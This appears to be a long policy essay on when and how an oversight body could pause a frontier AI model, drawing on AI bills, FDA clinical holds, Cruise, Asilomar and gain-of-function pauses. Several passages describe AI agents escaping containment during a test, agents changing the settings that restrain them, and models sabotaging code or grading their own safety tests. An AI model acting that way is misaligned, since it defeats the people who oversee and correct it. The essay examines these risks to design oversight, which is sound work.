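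The other ground for a pause is false or withheld information. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about its MCAS software. As a result, the software was missing from a key FAA training document, airplane manuals and pilot-training materials. Under American drug law, the Food and Drug Administration can already put a trial on hold if the brochure a company gives its researchers is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks.

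The FRONTIER Act instead punishes some false statements with fines. If one of the largest developers makes a material misrepresentation in its response to an outside assessment, it owes up to $1 million per violation per day. Developers in this group have at least $5 billion in revenue, so they could pay that for months. Even after the developer pays, a body that was misled about a model's safeguards still doesn't know how dangerous the model is, so it has a reason to pause the model until it finds out.

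An oversight body could abuse this power by pausing a model over a typing error. The trigger should therefore cover only incorrect information that could change the body's view of a serious danger, and the developer should be able to end the pause by correcting that information. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly excuses trivial violations of its own rules if the company corrects them within 30 days.

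### A sample trigger

A law could combine these elements as follows. The body may order a pause if it finds, in writing, that:

1. developing, using or releasing the model could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident or in a series with the same cause;
2. the harm would happen by a route that the body can describe, and tests, incidents or other evidence that outside experts can check support its main steps;
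3. the harm is likely enough, in the time the developer would need to put a working safeguard in place, to justify the cost of this order;
4. the model would add substantially to the danger, compared with what people could do without any frontier model; and
5. the order would prevent a substantial part of the harm.

The body may issue a short provisional order if it has reasonable grounds to believe that all five points hold, or if:

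- (a) the model has crossed a published capability threshold, or the developer has not run a required test for it, and the developer has not shown that its safeguards meet the published standard;
- (b) the model has broken through a control meant to contain it and acted on outside computers or people, and the developer has not shown that it can prevent a repeat; or
- (c) the developer has given false information, or withheld information it had to provide, that could change the body's view of a danger under point 1, and has not corrected it.

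Novelty, difficulty and public controversy are not grounds for an order by themselves.

Point 1 keeps the threshold that the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft share. Reporters called that threshold high, according to The News International. It should be high for an order that can stop a product entirely, since courts and ordinary regulators can deal with smaller harms. Counting a series of incidents together means the threshold also covers the case of the thousand fraudsters. "Damage" should include lost business, because a hospital that loses its computers for a week is badly hurt even if no machine is destroyed.

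Under the second point, officials cannot pause a model only because something could go wrong. They need evidence for the main steps that would lead to a catastrophe, since nobody can safely demonstrate a whole one. In the virus example, the test with amateurs would support one step, and the failed safeguards would support another.

Point 3 replaces "imminent" with a period of time. In December 2018, the FAA expected a software fix within months, but the MAX did not return to service until late 2020. Boeing was building about 50 planes a month. If all of them had kept flying for 20 months, the chance of another crash would have been about 14%, even at the FAA's low estimated rate. A body applying point 3 has to estimate how long a fix will really take and count the risk over that whole period, so a slow developer can't benefit from each day being fairly safe. The body uses the break-even probability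 again to compare this risk with the cost of the order.

Point 4 uses a world without frontier models as the baseline, because otherwise each developer could excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. But if a rival's equally capable model can already be downloaded, a pause may achieve almost nothing, in which case point 5 rules it out. Naming a rival should not be enough to establish this, so the body should compare what the two models can do.

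The grounds for a provisional order require less evidence because the order is short and officials will often know very little at first. Ground (a) lets the body act before any harm occurs. Under ground (b), once OpenAI had identified its agents in the Hugging Face break-in, the body could have stopped it from running more such tests until the company showed that the agents could not get out again. The body would not have had to predict a billion-dollar loss first, and OpenAI's customers could have kept using its released models. The words "broken through a control" exclude an agent that sends an email to the wrong person.

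Ground (c) gives developers a reason to correct the record quickly, but it works only if the body finds out that the record is wrong. The FAA did not learn the full extent of what Boeing's pilots had hidden until after both crashes.

The last sentence protects work like the laboratory's new training method, which reviewers might otherwise stop because they could not follow the mathematics.

Ground (a) will be the hardest to put into practice. Testers can measure reasonably well how much a model helps with biology or cyberattacks, but loss of control still has no agreed measure. For that risk, the body would mostly depend on ground (b), which applies only after a model has escaped.

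## Choosing how much to stop

Once the facts meet the trigger for a pause, the body still has to decide what to stop. Switching a model off for everyone is the simplest order to write, but if the danger comes from a single capability, most of the uses that order stops are harmless. A narrower order also needs less evidence, because a mistake does less harm. But if it is badly aimed, it can inconvenience thousands of customers without stopping the dangerous use.

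### A ladder of measures

An oversight body for AI could choose among eight measures, listed here roughly from the least disruptive to the most:

| Measure | Danger it suits | Cost to users | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a named fault | A fault the developer can fix before much harm is likely | Small, unless the fix makes the model refuse harmless requests | Repeat the test that found the fault |
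| Disable one capability | One dangerous skill or tool in an otherwise safe model | People with a good use for it lose it | Outside testers try to get it back |
| Limit speed or volume | Harm that takes many requests, such as mass fraud | Delays for heavy users | Usage logs, and test accounts that try to exceed the limit |
| Restrict some users | A skill that is safe only in vetted hands | Everyone else loses access, and vetted users face paperwork | Inspect account records, and try to sign up under a false identity |
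| Return to an earlier model | A danger that arrived with the newest version | Worse answers, and software that may need adjusting | Send questions that the two versions answer differently |
| Suspend release | Danger in ordinary use that nothing narrower controls | Everyone loses the model | Try every channel, including other companies' cloud services |
| Stop internal use | A model that may escape or sabotage work inside the company | Later products and slower repairs | Computer logs, inspections and staff interviews |
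| Stop training | A model too dangerous to exist, for example because thieves might take it | A longer wait for the next model | Electricity use, and records of what each group of chips is running |

The oversight body can impose a stronger measure without trying weaker ones first, but a stronger measure does not automatically include the weaker ones. For example, an order to stop training the next model leaves the current one on sale, and an order to suspend a release does not prevent agents from escaping during the company's own tests.

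A developer can easily disable a capability that is a separate tool, such as web browsing, by disconnecting it. A skill like designing toxins is spread through the model's weights, so the developer usually has to train the model to refuse requests for that skill or filter them out before they reach the model. People find ways around both safeguards.

Limits on volume are effective against harms that need volume. A gang that wants to defraud a million people has to send a million messages, but someone seeking instructions for a nerve agent may need only one long conversation.

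In April 2025, OpenAI voluntarily withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, and went back to an earlier version. This was possible because the earlier version still worked and did not have the problem. Going back does not help if the older model has the same dangerous skill.

The top two rungs, stopping internal use and stopping training, are harder to check because outsiders never see that work. A company that stops one training run will probably give the chips to another project, so an inspector who finds a busy data center learns very little about whether the run has stopped. Stopping internal use can also end the safety tests that would show whether the danger has gone, so the order should leave the developer a secure way to keep testing. Stopping a training run usually loses little progress, because developers regularly save copies of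 the unfinished model and can resume from the latest one.

### What the bills would let officials restrict

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would allow an order at almost any of these levels. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use, and could limit the order to particular people, purposes or access channels. For example, an order might close the programming interface but leave the chat website open. It could also apply only while a specified safeguard is missing, so the developer could end the restriction by installing it.

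If the developer could remove the imminent catastrophic risk by some corrective action, the order would have to describe that action. The Secretary could still issue an order when nobody knows of a fix, which is sensible because some of the worst dangers can't be fixed yet.

The bill requires the Secretary to rescind any part of an order that could be lifted without creating an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not require the Secretary to start with the narrowest order that would work. The rescission requirement protects developers from an overbroad order only after it has taken effect, and they may have to apply for relief. Congress could improve the bill by requiring the Secretary to explain in the order itself why a narrower one would not work.

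An order would also cover altered versions of the model, including copies that store the weights less precisely or delete some of them. It would extend to any model developed after the order and trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs, weights or internal workings. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid the order by making a trivial change and renaming the model.

Under this rule, the order still covers a model that the developer has retrained to remove the dangerous skill, because the retrained model counts as an altered version. The order could also hold up the model's successors even if they lack the fault, because developers often use one model's outputs to train the next. The bill lets the Secretary write exceptions into the order, and the obvious one is for any version that passes a stated test.

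The July bill leaves a gap in the response to smaller dangers, because its trigger is an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on LessWrong, states the complaint as "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". The private assessors whom the bill would license could recommend corrective action, but the emergency section does not let the Secretary order modest repairs for smaller dangers.

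Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. A corrective order in the new text would be most useful if it named the fault, set a deadline, and specified the test to show the fault was gone. It should also have a lower threshold than an emergency order, since telling a company to repair a filter affects its customers very little. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority as "targeted", but the eventual text will have to define that word.

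The AI Kill Switch Act would instead make companies build the controls first. The U.S. House of Representatives text would require them to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring gentler controls, such as slowing the model down or moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version, but could decide not to. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so if a company had built only the compulsory controls, the Secretary might find that no proportionate order was technically possible.

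The Kill Switch Act is weaker on the most restrictive measures. Its listed actions do not mention training. It initially covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year, so a laboratory that had trained a powerful model but sold nothing would be exempt unless the Secretary changed the definition. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no revenue minimum.

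### Why developers must build the controls in advance

A popular hosted model runs on many thousands of chips, often in several companies' data centers, and customers may reach it through a cloud provider instead of the developer. To remove one skill or block one group of users, the developer needs a list of every place the model runs and a separate control for each channel. Engineers can't easily build these on the day an order arrives. If the developer has only a single switch for the whole service, the oversight body must choose between a full shutdown and no restriction.

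AI agents with access to the company's systems might be able to change the settings meant to restrain them, so the shutdown controls should be on computers the agents cannot reach.

Nobody knows whether a control works until someone uses it, so an oversight body could require a yearly drill. The developer would cut off a set of test accounts, disable one tool, and move a small share of traffic to an earlier model while inspectors time each step. The drills would cost money and might briefly interrupt service, but they would help inspectors find problems, such as a forgotten copy of the model on a partner's server, before a real pause is needed.

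After a real order under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance using audits, operating data or an on-site inspection. Breaking the emergency rules could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

### When stopping does harm

Suppose a hospital uses a model to pick out the most urgent scans, and an order shuts the model down at noon. By one o'clock, a patient with a brain bleed may be waiting behind forty routine cases. A bank whose security staff use the same model to spot intruders would also lose it, possibly while the attackers kept using a different one.

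Companies recalling medical devices have also had to decide how much use to stop. In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and release particles or gases. It told patients on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop using them before speaking to a doctor, because losing the machine could be worse for them than the foam.

The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses the damage a shutdown order might do. The Secretary would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing rules about shutdown controls. But the emergency section only requires an order to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which leaves out the damage from the order itself. Users would learn of an order only after the Secretary had issued it. The FRONTIER Act would require each order to include a compliance timeline,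 which the Secretary could use to give hospitals a few extra days. However, its emergency section does not require anyone to find out which hospitals depend on the model.

Developers could fill much of that gap by keeping a current list of customers whose sudden loss of service might endanger people. Those customers should have a tested fallback, such as an earlier model, other software or enough staff to do the work by hand. For them, the body could delay the order or allow a limited use to continue, unless that use is itself the danger.

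### Clinical holds on drug trials

The Food and Drug Administration has used partial clinical holds for decades. A clinical hold is an order that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one already under way. A full hold stops all the clinical work the company has asked to do, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as one trial, one dose or the recruitment of new patients.

The agency may impose a hold if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the researchers are not qualified to run it, or if safety information is missing or misleading. It can also stop a later-stage trial if the design clearly cannot answer the trial's question. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, officials first try to settle the problem with the company. As a result, many faults never lead to an order.

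When an agency puts a hold on a drug trial already under way, the company may not recruit anyone new, and patients normally come off the drug. Because stopping treatment is not automatically safe, the agency can let patients continue if that is safer for them.

In June 2022, the agency put a partial hold on trials of tolebrutinib, Sanofi's experimental drug for multiple sclerosis, after some patients suffered liver injuries. American sites stopped enrolling patients, and anyone who had taken the drug for less than 60 days had to stop, while the rest could continue. The 60-day cutoff makes sense for an injury that tends to appear early in treatment, because the remaining patients had already passed much of the dangerous period.

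An AI body could similarly stop new sign-ups while established customers with clean records kept their access. The comparison with harm to patients' livers is imperfect because people who misuse AI may deliberately try to get around the order. A customer can behave well for a year and then attack someone, or sell the account to a person who will.

The agency lets most drug trials begin without a full or partial hold. In a one-year pilot study of applications to start testing drugs in people, Lapteva and Pariser (2016) found that the agency's drug center put about 9% on hold because of problems with the plan for treating patients, the toxicology, or the quality of the drug. An agency can therefore have broad grounds for stopping work and still use them sparingly. The rate does not establish whether the agency held the right 9%, and a similar rate for frontier models might be far too high or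 far too low.

### Cruise and California's driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles tried two levels of restriction on the robotaxi company Cruise within ten weeks. First, in August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, the department asked the company to halve its driverless fleet during the department's investigation. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Halving the fleet roughly halves the expected number of crashes but does not make each trip safer.

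On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. A driverless car should usually pull over after a collision to make the situation safe, but here doing so injured her further.

The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on October 24. It cited an unreasonable risk to the public and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video.

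Even this was a partial order. Cruise could still test its cars in California with a safety driver behind the wheel, and the department left competitors such as Waymo alone. The order fitted both problems fairly well, because a driver could take over if the software misjudged a collision, and officials who doubted what Cruise had told them no longer had to rely on the company to keep driverless cars safe. Although the order was narrow, the consequences were not small. Two days later, Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless cars across the country, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

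In August, Cruise had agreed to a request to cut its fleet. In April 2025, the department proposed rules that would give it more options between doing nothing and suspending a permit, including limits on a fleet's size and on where, how fast and in what weather it could drive. A separate state law, effective July 2026, lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area, so it needs to have built a system for doing this beforehand.

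These limits are easier to apply to cars than to AI models. An inspector can count cars, and a car limited to 35 miles an hour is clearly less dangerous. Restricting a model to "research use" only works if someone checks what thousands of customers are doing with it.

### A worked choice: one dangerous skill

Suppose a hosted model with two million customers turns out to be very good at attacking the controllers that run water pumps. Testers have confirmed the skill and found nothing else alarming. An earlier version of the model lacks this skill. The controllers' manufacturer needs 60 days to get a fix to every water company.

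Officials estimate a 10% chance of a serious attack using the model during those 60 days and $3 billion in damage if one occurs, for an expected loss of $300 million. The table subtracts the full cost of a restriction because customers bear it whether or not an attack would have happened. All the figures are invented.

| Order for 60 days | Expected harm averted | Cost to users | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
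| Correct the fault, with no restriction meanwhile | $30 million | $1 million | $29 million |
| Limit each account's requests | $45 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| Disable the skill for everyone | $210 million | $25 million | $185 million |
| Disable the skill except for vetted defenders | $225 million | $10 million | $215 million |
| Return everyone to the earlier model | $270 million | $120 million | $150 million |
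| Suspend the model | $285 million | $600 million | −$315 million |

The best order disables the skill for everyone except vetted security staff, who can use it to protect some pumps before the repair arrives. The limit on requests works poorly because an attacker needs only a few good answers. Stopping internal use or training would not help, since the danger comes from outsiders using the released model.

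The choice depends on the filter that blocks the skill. The table assumes that the filter and the defenders' work avert a combined 75% of the expected harm. If they averted less than about 53%, returning to the earlier model would be better. Testers should therefore attack the filter repeatedly before the body relies on it. If a filter blocks 70% of individual attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once.

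Larger stakes also favor a stronger measure. With the other figures unchanged, returning to the earlier model becomes the better choice once the possible damage exceeds about $7.3 billion. Suspending the model becomes better still only above $96 billion, because suspension prevents little additional harm.

The order could bar the developer from letting anyone except the vetted defenders use the model, through any channel, to find or exploit flaws in pump controllers. It should cover altered copies but exempt any version that withstands the testers' attacks. It could also require the developer to move everyone except the defenders to the earlier model within a day if testers beat the filter. The developer would have to keep that model running in the meantime, with enough spare computers to serve two million people.

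## Keeping research and small trials open

A pause aimed at dangerous work usually stops some safe work too, because officials have to write the order before they have looked closely at everything it covers. Without an exception for them, the order against attacks on water pumps, for example, would also have blocked the people protecting the pumps. Biologists have faced this problem before. They halted some of their own experiments in 1974 and had working rules within two years. In 2014, the US government paused funding for a different set of experiments. It expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three.

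### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

By 1973, biologists could join DNA from two different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and settle in people, and nobody had the data to rule this out.

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied, perhaps partly because it also called for an international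 meeting early the next year.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to discuss recombinant DNA. They sorted experiments by estimated risk, from minimal to high, instead of trying to decide whether the whole technique was safe. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matches each risk level to a degree of containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A laboratory could test whether a weakened strain survived, even though nobody knew whether a modified gut bacterium would spread among people. A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

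The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then held up the riskier categories of work for several months. As researchers gained experience without an outbreak, NIH relaxed the guidelines, and in 1982 the Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin from engineered bacteria. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the guidelines after nearly 50 years. It would cover all biohazards and reduce administrative requirements for low-risk research.

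Asilomar's good reputation is partly due to luck. Most of the people who wrote the rules wanted to do the experiments, and the experiments turned out to be much safer than they had feared.

### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new trait or strengthens an existing one. Most of it is harmless, and the controversy is about a small part. In 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin published experiments that made bird flu viruses spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

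On October 17, 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals via the respiratory route. MERS and SARS are respiratory diseases that had each killed hundreds of people. In answers to researchers' questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said the pause did not cover computer modeling or work on isolated genes. This distinction was easy to follow, and Kawaoka's team was able to study mutations in flu viruses without using live virus, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

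The word "mammals" caused more trouble. Ralph Baric, a virologist at the University of North Carolina, was altering the MERS virus to make mice ill so that researchers could test vaccines and drugs on them. Baric told WFDD that mice don't sneeze, and that adapting the virus to them makes it worse at infecting human cells. NIH replied that a virus that becomes more harmful in one mammal may become more harmful in people. That was a fair reason to check the mouse studies, and the check was short. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, agreed that the coronavirus work could resume, and by December NIH had exempted all five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014).

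The exemption was badly worded for such cases. An agency head could grant it only if the research was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security, but the best argument for the mouse studies was that they were not very dangerous. Researchers whose project was safe but not urgent could only argue that the pause had never covered it.

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that by the end, NIH director Francis Collins counted 21 paused projects, 10 of which had received funding through exemptions. If those exemptions were right, almost half of the projects should have gone ahead.

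Officials had allowed six months for an expert board's recommendations and three more for a policy. The board took about 20 months and commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. The policy took another 18 months, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on December 19, 2017.

The new framework sent the riskiest proposals to a panel in the health department, which applied eight criteria. One was that researchers had no equally effective but safer way to answer their question. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told CIDRAP that researchers could always meet this criterion by asking a narrow enough question. For example, only a dangerous experiment can establish whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, but the answer may not be worth much. Inglesby pointed to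 another gap, an exemption for disease surveillance, since a virus made for surveillance is no safer than the same virus made for another purpose.

### The biosafety case for the pause

There were good reasons to stop the flu experiments. In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus. Lipsitch told Scientific American that most such accidents come from human mistakes, and that an infected worker spreads a virus better than a leak does. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s were meant to die outside the laboratory, but a flu virus that researchers have adapted to spread through the air may spread that way if it escapes, and nobody could get it back.

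In 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a year of this work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory was less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differed by a factor of more than three million, and it is hard to see how any panel could have reached a compromise between them. Fouchier had predicted this problem, telling KRCU that "in the end it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere."

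The pause applied only to federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could have continued. Critics also doubt that it stopped the right research. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes an NIH committee relying on assumptions in 2016 when it allowed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The pause may therefore have been too broad for the mouse studies and too lax elsewhere.

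### The policy since May 2025

President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, began another halt. In June, NIH announced that it would accept no exception requests for research that met the order's definition of "dangerous gain-of-function". By late July, it had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 concerned tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy group that opposed the suspensions. Officials had flagged 12 of these under a clause about making an organism resist treatment. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system.

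The same group, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list that agency reviewers considered safe. NIH said in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* that staff should have listed every project that might meet the definition, and had wrongly shortened the list themselves. Both accounts can be true, because an order to stop everything that might be covered will stop safe projects even if everyone follows it correctly. NIH had also ruled out exceptions.

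The government missed its September 2025 deadline for a replacement policy (Reason, 2025) and released it on July 20, 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater harmfulness, easier spread, resistance to treatment and a changed range of hosts. A project that only might produce one of these outcomes goes to a new review body, which should answer within 90 days where practicable.

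The policy helpfully counts research as having "the potential" for an outcome only if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But researchers who fail to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years, so a cautious university may avoid the area. Reardon (2026) reports in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that Lipsitch, who favors tighter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safer facilities and training instead of a ban.

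The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies issue guidance and the new review process exists. The policy's deadlines for guidance are in mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were still on hold in September. By early December, there was no public report that the suspension had ended.

### Why Asilomar ended sooner

The scientists at Asilomar asked how to do each experiment safely, so a laboratory that could provide the right containment could get started. Officials in 2014 asked a harder question, whether the benefits of a whole class of research justified its risks. They also made every project without an exemption wait for the same government-wide policy, including projects that worried hardly anyone.

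The hazards were different too. Containment levels work well when laboratories can contain the hazard, and critics of the flu experiments doubted that any laboratory staffed by people could do so reliably. So a long pause was not simply a bureaucratic failure. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argues that the dispute was always political, and that virologists lost public trust by failing to face this. A meeting made up mostly of scientists probably could not have settled the dispute.

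An oversight body can still sort projects by hazard, as scientists did at Asilomar. It could group the affected projects in the first weeks of a pause and let each group resume once its own safeguards are in place.

### The Michigan checklist

Reviewers can also stop research that carries almost no risk. In 2004, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues began introducing a five-step checklist in more than 100 intensive-care units in Michigan. Doctors inserting a catheter into a large vein were to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use sterile drapes and clothing, avoid the groin if possible, and remove unneeded catheters. Within three months, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero.

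After a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections found in 2007 that Johns Hopkins had not given the project the required ethics review or handled consent properly. The researchers stopped collecting data. After a public outcry, the office announced in February 2008 that the hospitals could continue, and that the original study would probably have qualified for a quick review and a waiver of consent.

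The office was applying an existing rule. The project was research because the team was studying the results, and the university could have avoided much of the trouble by classifying it correctly. But a hospital that adopted the same checklist without measuring anything would have needed no review. The rule therefore put the burden on measurement, which was the safest part. An AI law would repeat this mistake if it required permission to test a model for dangerous behavior but not to use it.

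### Research exemptions and staged release

The obvious way to protect research is to exempt it, but people can then label other activities as research. Japan's whaling is a well-documented example. A moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s, but governments could still issue permits for scientific whaling. Under a program that began in 2005, Japan killed about 3,600 minke whales, and the meat went on sale. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. The judges asked whether the program's design fitted its stated aims, and found poorly explained sample sizes, no end date and very few scientific papers. They did not treat the meat sales as decisive.

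An AI developer could use an exemption in a similar way. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and a million people signed up within five days. The label had no legal effect then, but lawyers could stretch the FRONTIER Act's exception for models given to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation to cover a similar launch.

American drug law offers a better model for a research exemption. A company may not commercially distribute or test-market an experimental drug, and may not drag out a trial once it has enough data to apply for approval. It also usually needs permission to charge patients. An AI exemption could likewise forbid advertising and require a written research question, a maximum number of users, an end date and a report to the oversight body.

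A staged release can grow larger than the oversight body intended. If a developer may admit 300 laboratories and each opens 50 accounts, a trial meant to be small has 15,000 users. The limit should therefore count people, and the developer should have to cut off anyone who resells access.

A trial can also reassure people too much. If 300 users cause no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% per user, at the 95% confidence level. Vetted users also differ from the public. If one member of the public in 100,000 would use a model to attack someone, a random group of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including such a person, and the chance should be lower still for a vetted group. Staged release finds common faults well, but the body needs hired attackers to learn what a rare malicious user could do.

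### Sandboxes, containment levels and advance rulings

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial under relaxed rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016. Firms could test products on a limited number of real customers, usually for a few months, with safeguards such as a compensation plan. The authority received 146 applications in the first two rounds and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round moved toward a wider launch.

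In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and three other economists compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that had not. Firms that entered went on to raise about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. This is decent evidence that supervised trials help new firms, although the authority chose which firms to admit, and investors may have been responding to that choice. These results are not evidence about safety, because investment does not measure harm to customers.

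A firm can abuse a sandbox by treating admission as official approval, or by extending the test until it amounts to a launch under easier rules. The financial sandbox also depends on any harm falling on participants, who have agreed to take part and can get their money back. This approach suits an AI model that helps people fill in tax forms, but not one that might help a customer attack a stranger.

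Containment levels, Asilomar's main legacy, let researchers keep working on something dangerous if they can contain it. A laboratory can evade them by classifying its work one level too low, or by installing the required equipment while its staff ignore the procedures. Inspectors should therefore check the classification as well as the equipment.

With an advance ruling, a developer learns whether a pause covers a project before spending money on it. NIH made such rulings case by case in 2014, and Fouchier asked for clearer definitions so that he could continue work that worried nobody. The oversight body should rule quickly, be bound by its rulings, and publish them with confidential details removed so that others can rely on the reasoning. A weakness is that the applicant supplies the facts, so a ruling should cover only the project described and lapse if the work changes or the description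 was false. Under the 2026 U.S. Government policy, researchers certify their own proposals, but the review body may audit up to 25% of the certificates in which researchers report no danger.

### What should continue while an AI model is paused

Work that shows whether a paused model is dangerous, or makes it less so, should normally continue. This includes testing the model, studying its weights, retraining it and attacking its new safeguards. The developer must also keep the records investigators need. If the danger comes only from members of the public, as with the water pumps, other internal work can continue too.

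Biology offers a tempting line that does not transfer well. The 2014 pause left out computer modeling, and the 2026 policy generally does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs a new biological agent, because the ban begins when someone plans to make it. With AI, the files on the computer are the product. A body has to control what the model can reach, so it could adapt containment levels like this:

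| Level | Work allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studying the weights without running the model | Secure computers and access logs |
| 2 | Asking the model questions | Named staff only, with no tools or internet access |
| 3 | Testing agents on simulated networks | No route to outside systems, fake passwords, few agents, and staff watching who can cut the power |
| 4 | Testing a model that has already escaped | Separate hardware, an outside observer, and a plan the body has approved |

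The conditions should depend on what the model might do, whatever the developer's purpose. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so testing should not get a blanket exemption. At level 4, OpenAI could have investigated the escape with a few agents instead of tens of thousands, and added more only after the controls had worked.

Internal use is itself dangerous when the model might escape or sabotage the company's work. A model that writes security software could leave a vulnerability in it, and one that helps train its successor could pass on the fault that led to the pause. In those cases, the pause order should stop staff from using the model for ordinary coding and research, even though customers have no access to it. The developer also should not let the model write or grade its own safety tests, since a favorable result would then prove little.

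A company could still relabel ordinary product work as safety research. Inspectors can compare the approved test plan with the computing time the paused model uses. If the plan needs 100 chips for a week and the model has been running on 10,000 for a month, the company is probably using it for something else.

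## Time limits, hearings and the way out of a pause

Exemptions for safe work matter less if the pause ends on time. The 2014 funding pause on virus research had no expiry date and overran by more than two years. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to avoid this by attaching a deadline to almost every step. The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026. The details below come from the July text, which Trahan's November revisions may change.

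### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

Every pause under the bill starts with a provisional order, because the Secretary of Commerce can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary can skip the warning, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

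Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Monday, March 1, 2027. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the latest possible dates would be:

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---:|---|
| March 1 | 0 | The order takes effect |
| March 4 | 3 | Congress must have a copy |
| March 11 | 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
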